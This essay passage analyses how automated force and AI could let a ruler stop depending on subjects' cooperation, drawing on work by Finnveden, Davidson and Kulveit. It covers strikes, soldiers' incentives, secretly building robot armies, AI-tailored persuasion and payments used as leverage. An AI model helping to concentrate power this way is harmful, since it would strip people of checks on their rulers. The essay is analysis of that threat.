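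A regime with automated force no longer has to fear mutiny, but it can still run out of money. The dependence objection applies here, because a strike hurts the ruler only if he needs those particular strikers. Automation also reduces the revenue he needs. If machines did the work of soldiers and police for 10 a year instead of the 40 in the earlier example, the government could lose nine-tenths of its revenue of 100 and still pay for them. Strikers also have to feed themselves during a strike, and in Myanmar they suffered from theirs sooner than the generals did.

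Threats would still spoil careful work, so a ruler who needed it from his subjects would have to offer them something for it.

Once production is also automated, a general strike puts little pressure on the regime, and people's only remaining leverage is sabotage. They may also depend on the regime for food and electricity while it needs nothing from them. The two sides on LessWrong were arguing about this situation. Whether automated coercion could replace cooperation would probably vary from place to place. An offshore gas platform is much easier to defend than a pipeline through a city, and the robots would probably be most effective where few people lived.

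Finnveden and colleagues consider a regime that would be unaffected if its subjects refused to do anything at all. They argue that it could cheaply watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building dangerous weapons or a rival power. It could still lose a war with another state or lose control of its own machines.

A commenter on the essay doubted that AI would cure the old weaknesses of concentrated power: flattery that cuts rulers off from the truth, deputies who become rivals, and disputed successions. Using AI deputies might prevent such rivalries. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could also solve the succession problem, because the regime could store a detailed record of the ruler's goals and regularly check its machines against a fresh copy of that record. Nobody has tried anything like this, so their claim that it could work for millions of years rests entirely on reasoning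 about what AI will be able to do.

### Getting there

Any regime would need people to build an automated force. Engineers have to design the robots, taxpayers or investors have to pay for them, and soldiers have to let them into the barracks. A ruler who had already lost everyone's cooperation could hardly build such a force.

To build an automated force, a ruler would only need his people to do their jobs, not to consent to being ruled by machines. The engineers might think they were building a defence against a foreign enemy. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push governments into deploying robots before they have good safeguards. One of their scenarios begins with a popular president who fills the government with loyal AI systems despite protests and resignations. A leader like this could use the goodwill of his first years in office to build a force that would no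 longer depend on public support.

Soldiers who saw this coming would have reason to act early. The recruit in the earlier example would fire on a crowd if he put the regime's chances of survival above 65 per cent. If he expects a robot to take his job next year, the regime's survival is worth less to him. With his gain from having obeyed a surviving regime reduced from 10 to 4, he would fire only if he put its chances above 93 per cent. A ruler is therefore most vulnerable between announcing the robots and having enough of them.

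The leader could reduce the danger by promising the soldiers generous pensions, but they would have to believe that he would keep paying once he no longer needed them. His closest allies would have the same reason to doubt him, since Davidson and colleagues warn that he could eventually replace them too. Keeping the plan secret might work better. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader with highly automated factories could build an army without human workers who might expose the plan, though he would first need the factories.

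A ruler with oil money might one day buy police robots abroad, as African governments have bought surveillance systems. This would free him from relying on his own soldiers but make him dependent on the exporter, who could stop sending parts or software updates. A small regime with a powerful ally, like Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, might therefore be able to rule without its people's cooperation long before any country could do without people altogether.

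### Rulers who keep people content

A ruler with such machines might keep his people content and so never have to use them against a rebellion. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. His government did not depend on his subjects' taxes, but it still thought their goodwill was worth paying for.

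AI could make this kind of generosity much cheaper. Household spending accounts for about 70 per cent of US output. If AI made an economy ten times as productive, a ruler could keep everyone at their old standard of living with about 7 per cent of its output. Even a ruler who cared nothing for their welfare might well prefer that to the expense and risk of fighting them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and many people would probably be glad to live in it.

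Persuasion could have a similar effect. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who alone has access to the best AI advice on political strategy and keeps winning elections with perfectly judged messages. He would have real legitimacy, and he could dismantle every check on his power before people changed their minds.

But people who live on such a ruler's payments are in a much weaker position than Levi's taxpayers, whose rulers keep their promises partly because taxpayers can stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains economic leverage over its citizens if it hands out income instead of collecting it. The ruler can cut the payments to a troublesome town, and the town has no taxes to withhold in return.
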